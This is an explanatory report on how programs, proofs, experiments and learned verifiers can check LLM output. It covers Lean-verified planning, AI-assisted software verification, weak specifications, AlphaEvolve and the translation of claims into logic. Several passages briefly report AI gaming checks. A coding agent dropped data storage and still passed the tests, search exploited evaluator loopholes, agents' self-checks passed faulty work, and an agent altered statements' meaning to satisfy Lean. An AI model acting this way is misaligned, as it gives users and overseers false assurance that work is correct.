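In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) obtained a much stronger guarantee. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a program that solves every problem of a given kind and a Lean proof that it does. In one kind of problem, a man walks from a shed to a gate, where he must tighten some nuts. Each spanner works only once, and he can't go back for more. The program has him pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut.

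Lean accepted proofs for 12 of the 13 kinds of problem. Producing each program and its proof took between 9 and 54 minutes. The program for the 13th kind, which involves transporting packages, solved every test problem and may well be correct, but GPT-5.6 Sol could not prove that it would always work. Experts had to work out by hand whether earlier LLM-written programs with perfect test scores would solve every problem.

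### Who wrote the rules?

People wrote the rules behind most of these guarantees. In LLM-Modulo, an expert prepares them once for each kind of problem, with an LLM's help. NeurASP needed only 25 examples because people had supplied the rules of Sudoku, while a network that had to learn them from data needed 216,000. Hybrids have this advantage only where somebody knows the rules and can write them down.

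Stein and colleagues supplied the rules of each task and a precise description of the problems the program had to solve. They also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a strategy from earlier work with LLMs. One of their conditions is that there are at least as many spanners as nuts, because otherwise some problems would be impossible and no one could prove that the program solves them all. But if someone wrote too strict a condition, such as requiring exactly one nut, Lean could accept a proof for a program that fails whenever there are two.

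LLMs can write rules too, but they have often written the wrong ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which most of the models' PDDL had valid syntax, but only 25% to 34% of it had the correct meaning. GPT-5.4's results with a planner suggest that newer models do much better on familiar kinds of problem. To cover as many subjects as an LLM does, Yang is trying to merge existing symbolic systems instead of having experts write every rule.

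Even simple rules can be ambiguous. The trip-planning test in the table counts a travel day as a day in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure, so they lost points for schedules that many travelers would accept. A symbolic planner can't settle which reading is right, because it uses whichever one somebody has written down.

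## What can be checked where nothing can be proved?

Programs can check many things outside mathematics, such as whether software crashes or a prescription exceeds the maximum dose. But someone has to state each requirement precisely first, and the checks get weaker as we move from software to science and then to claims in ordinary language. In much of medicine, business and everyday life, the final test is the judgment of a person or a trained network.

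### Tests and proofs in software

Software comes closest to mathematics because programs follow exact rules. A test runs a program on one input, while a proof can cover every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, far too many to test.

Until recently, such proofs were too much work for nearly all software. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

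AI has greatly reduced the work of proving software correct. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe verifying xv6, a Unix-like system with a core of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. Claude agents helped them write 1.6 million lines of proof, and they found 11 bugs along the way. The agents needed a lot of guidance, with instructions about three times as long as the paper. Small jobs need less. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that several LLMs can prove four subtle properties of part of a decompression program in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

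Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) extends the approach to software already in use. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover whether the programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, for inputs under 64 MB. They don't cover whether the output is correct, so an image library could pass and still display the wrong image.

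Proofs seem to remove the errors they cover. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Claude used more than 105 million test runs to look for bugs in lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and verified. It found no memory errors in the verified code. It found one bug in a part that nobody had verified and another in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assume to be correct.

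### How can a verified program be wrong?

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what it should do. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and tries it on [3, 1, 3]:

| Specification | A wrong output it allows |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [ ] |
| The output is in order and contains every number in the input | [1, 3] |
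| The output is in order and contains every number exactly as often as the input does | None |

A program that always returns an empty list meets the first specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Lean would accept a proof that the program meets this specification for every input, although the program discards the whole input. The third specification allows only [1, 3, 3]. For a list of customers, even the third specification would leave open whether two people with the same name should stay in their original order.

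Tests can be just as inadequate. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, a change that still passed the tests.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show that a program can pass a verifier and still fail tests. They used another team's method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 77.4% passed thorough tests. About 95% of the accepted programs didn't state what the output should be, though Dafny still checked other things, such as that the programs always finish.

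Their own method requires every proof to refer to a separate specification, which an AI agent also writes. Even so, 11% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 15% on another. Some of these failures may come from faulty tests or from converting the programs into another language, but a specification can easily be too weak. In one of their examples, the program should find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer is not negative, so a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes.

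It helps to test the specification itself on outputs known to be right or wrong. The sorting example fails this test as soon as the developer tries an empty list. The agent that wrote the code should not be the only one to run such tests. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes cases in which the agents' own checks passed faulty work, and independent reviews and tests found the faults.

Tolmach and Klaus conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the evidence supports their conclusion. Where nobody has written a specification, LLMs can look for behavior that breaks a program's unwritten rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of doing this, and the simplest worked best.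 The test then depends on a neural network's judgment of what the developers meant.

### Searching for a better score

Many practical problems have no single right answer, but a program can still score each attempt. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, uses such scores to improve computer programs. A person supplies a working program and an evaluator that runs any version of the program and returns a score. Gemini models propose changes, and the evaluator scores each new version. The system stores the best versions and includes some of them as examples in later prompts.

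One task was to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The evaluator confirms that no circles overlap and adds up the radii. This proves that an arrangement is allowed and better than the previous record, but not that it is the best possible.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Anyone can confirm by algebra that the new method is correct. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing resources. A good score in simulation could only predict that the rule would work, so Google had to use it to find out.

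A search for high scores will also find any loopholes in the evaluator. If the evaluator lets circles overlap by a millionth to allow for rounding, the circles in the winning arrangement may overlap by that full amount. Terence Tao and three colleagues had to tighten evaluators for this reason when they later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems.

Later systems have tried to use fewer attempts. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, from September 2025, reached a record on the circle problem after about 150 evaluations. Using fewer attempts matters a great deal when each evaluation is a physical experiment, but little for the circle problem, where a computer can check each attempt almost instantly.

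### Experiments as verifiers

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a laboratory in which GPT-5 designed experiments and robots carried them out. They aimed to make a protein more cheaply, using a mixture of cell parts instead of living cells. A program first rejected designs that the robots could not run. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40%.

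GPT-5 needed three rounds over two months to beat the previous record. The robots tested about 6,000 mixtures in an average round of about three weeks, but GPT-5 could learn from the results only a few times. Each mixture also used chemicals and robot time, so a bad guess cost money. Joscha Bach's 90% nonsense would be expensive here, and even more expensive in a clinical trial that takes years.

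A wrong answer can pass an experiment by luck. If 1,000 mixtures are equally good and the measurements have a typical random error of 5%, the one that looks best will probably seem about 16% better than average. A laboratory can catch this by retesting the mixtures that scored best, which takes more time.

Symbolic checks can reduce the number of experiments needed. In *Symbolic Neural Generation with Applications to Lead Discovery in Drug Design*, Srinivasan, Dash and colleagues (2025) started with a few molecules known to block a protein, only five in their main case. One program learned logical rules that describe suitable molecules, a language model proposed new molecules, and the system rejected those that broke the rules. Experts thought several of the remaining molecules were worth making and testing. Such rules can exclude a molecule for being too heavy, but they can't show that a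 drug works, which takes an experiment.

### What gets lost in translation into logic?

A small error in translating an ordinary claim into logic can change its meaning. The translation might turn "Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding" into a claim that it always does, or "Not all the patients recovered" into a claim that none did. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists errors of this kind, including misplaced negations, swapped roles and possibilities stated as facts.

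The best measurements come from mathematics, where the meaning of a statement is unusually clear. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 198 of them. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of those 198 translations, or 27%, did not match the original statements.

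In one case, the original says that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The translation is valid Lean but false, because the set that contains only the zero matrix meets its conditions without containing the identity.

Letting the agent see Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that Lean accepted by 49 percentage points. But an agent can remove an error by changing the statement's meaning, and 22 of those points came from translations that two LLM judges did not both judge faithful.

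Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid Lean for about 95% of the statements. A judge rejected 54 of their translations, but a closer review, also by AI models, found real errors in only four. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, so the overall error rate is unknown. Both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

People make these mistakes too. *ReForm* (2025) reports errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in one widely used collection and 38.5% in another. *Fyan* (2026) explains that a missed error is worse than a false alarm because the faulty statement goes into the library, and every later proof that uses it proves something other than what the author wrote. A false alarm only requires another attempt at the translation.

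Everyday claims are probably harder to formalize than mathematical ones, because their words have no agreed definitions. Even if a system translated each sentence into formal language correctly 95% of the time, it would get a 20-sentence medical history entirely right only 36% of the time, assuming independent errors. Experts could check the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but there are too many medical histories for them to check each one.

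Even a good translation guarantees nothing unless the system enforces it. In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) translated accounting rules into logic for a system that answers financial questions. The system was 94.7% accurate with the rules and about 90% accurate without them. But it put the rules into the model's prompt as advice and never checked the answers against them. The gain shows that the rules helped the model, but it doesn't measure what a checker would add.

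### Must certainty and scope trade off?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has suggested that no AI system can be both provably reliable and very broad. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, writes this as:

C × S ≤ k

C is certainty, defined as 1 minus the highest probability of error on any input. S is scope, the Kolmogorov complexity of the set of possible inputs plus that of the set of possible outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a set is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. The constant k is the same for every "sufficiently expressive" system and lies between 0 and 1. A system with perfect certainty would therefore have a scope of at most k.

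The general idea is plausible, but the formula has serious problems. A verified sorting program has a certainty of 1, and its scope is surely more than one bit, so it breaks the rule unless we declare it insufficiently expressive. Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of breadth. A few lines of code can list every possible text, so the set of all texts has low complexity. A list of a million random phone numbers has much higher complexity, so this measure could rate a phone directory as wider in scope than a chatbot.

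Certainty seems to depend on whether anyone can define a correct answer. We can be certain that a sorting program works on any list because the correct result can be specified in a few words. Judging whether a two-line joke is funny is a much narrower task, but nobody can specify what makes an answer correct.

Floridi suggests putting a small proved core inside a broad unproved system. In a self-driving car, engineers might verify the braking controller and use a neural network to interpret camera images. The proof can guarantee that the controller brakes when the network detects a pedestrian, but the car could still hit a pedestrian the network misses.

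The core can guarantee more when everything has to pass through it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof covers a sandbox in which xv6 can run any program. The theorem puts no limit on what the program prints, but guarantees that it cannot damage the core of the operating system. Certainty about this one property of any program is a good answer to the claim that certainty requires a narrow system, but it does not ensure that the program's output is true. A chatbot in the sandbox could not damage the core but could still give bad medical advice.

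### Bengio's Scientist AI

Most everyday questions call for a degree of confidence instead of a proof. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a design for this in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" has one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that uses the theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer:

P(answer) = the sum over all theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

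Suppose a patient has a high fever, and the system considers three explanations. The numbers are made up:

| Explanation | Probability before the fever | Chance of a high fever | Probability after the fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 90% | 5% | 36% |
| Flu | 9% | 80% | 58% |
| Pneumonia | 1% | 80% | 6% |

The system multiplies the two middle columns and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. It can then recommend an X-ray because a 6% chance of pneumonia is worth checking, even though flu is more likely.

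Bengio also wants the system to treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and to estimate separately whether it is true. The main aim is safety. A Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and could block another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

The design resembles Bach's and uses neural networks for both parts, so its probabilities are only as good as the training. If the first part never outputs pneumonia as a possibility, the second cannot evaluate it.

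In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit with about $30 million in funding, to develop the design. A good test of a working version would be whether its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur, including on kinds of questions it was not trained on.

### Can anyone prove that an AI is safe?

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 others, including Bengio and Christian Szegedy, proposes three components: a world model that describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

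For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how food and insulin change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might require that the pump never give a dose that pushes blood sugar below a safe level. The verifier would have to prove this for every sequence of meals and doses the model allows.

The proof covers only the model, and a real patient may catch an infection or miscount a meal. Floridi cites a 2024 survey by Andrew Dickson, who argues that such guarantees are often possible only in simplified simulations. The model can also contain errors. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the standard formal description of the processor, and a human body is much harder to describe than a processor.

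Supporters reply that a model can be useful without being exact. It can allow a patient's response to insulin to be anywhere from half to twice the usual strength, and the proof then has to cover the whole range. The pump can also compare its readings with the model's predictions and switch to a simple, cautious program when they don't match.

This is a good reply for pumps and aircraft, where engineers know most of what can go wrong and a safe fallback exists. But a wider range makes the proof harder, and eventually there may be no dose of insulin that is safe in every case, while giving none is also dangerous. For a general-purpose assistant, nobody has a world model that covers all the effects of giving advice, or a specification of which effects are acceptable.

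Some engineering systems divide the work in a similar way without claiming a complete proof. In Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues' *GURU* (2026), neural networks propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and established physics software makes the final decision. In simulations of airflow around 100 unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the share of runs that settled on a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74%. A stable solution can still be wrong about the real aircraft, so engineers also need measurements.

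Max Tegmark, another co-author of the 2024 paper, hopes to avoid relying on networks that nobody understands. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, he suggests that a person write the specification and an AI write the program and a proof that it meets the specification. He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn more of what they know into code. If he is right, people could trust the code without trusting the network that wrote it, but they would still have to get the specification right.

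### Which tests can a program apply today?

Bach's tests for knowledge can all be partly automated. Suppose an AI system recommends an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia:

| Criterion | What a program can check | What still takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The dose is within the limit and the patient has no recorded allergy to the drug | Whether the record is complete |
| Proof | The dosing software meets its specification | Whether the specification covers what the patient needs |
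| Known source | The cited trial exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the trial supports this recommendation |
| Experiment | The trial's result passes a statistical test chosen in advance | Whether the trial was well designed and included similar patients |
| Weight of evidence | The arithmetic of the probabilities is right | Which explanations to consider and how likely each was at the start |

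The checks in the middle column are useful and easy to run. They would catch an invented trial or a dangerous dose, even when the network assigns it high confidence. But a recommendation can pass all of them and still be wrong because the patient does not have pneumonia.

A learned verifier can take over some of the judgments in the last column. Hospitals can estimate its false-pass rate from past cases, since they often find out later what was wrong with a patient, and businesses can do the same with sales forecasts. For a question such as why the Roman Republic fell, no later result will settle which answer was right, so a developer can measure how often a verifier agrees with historians but not how often it is correct.
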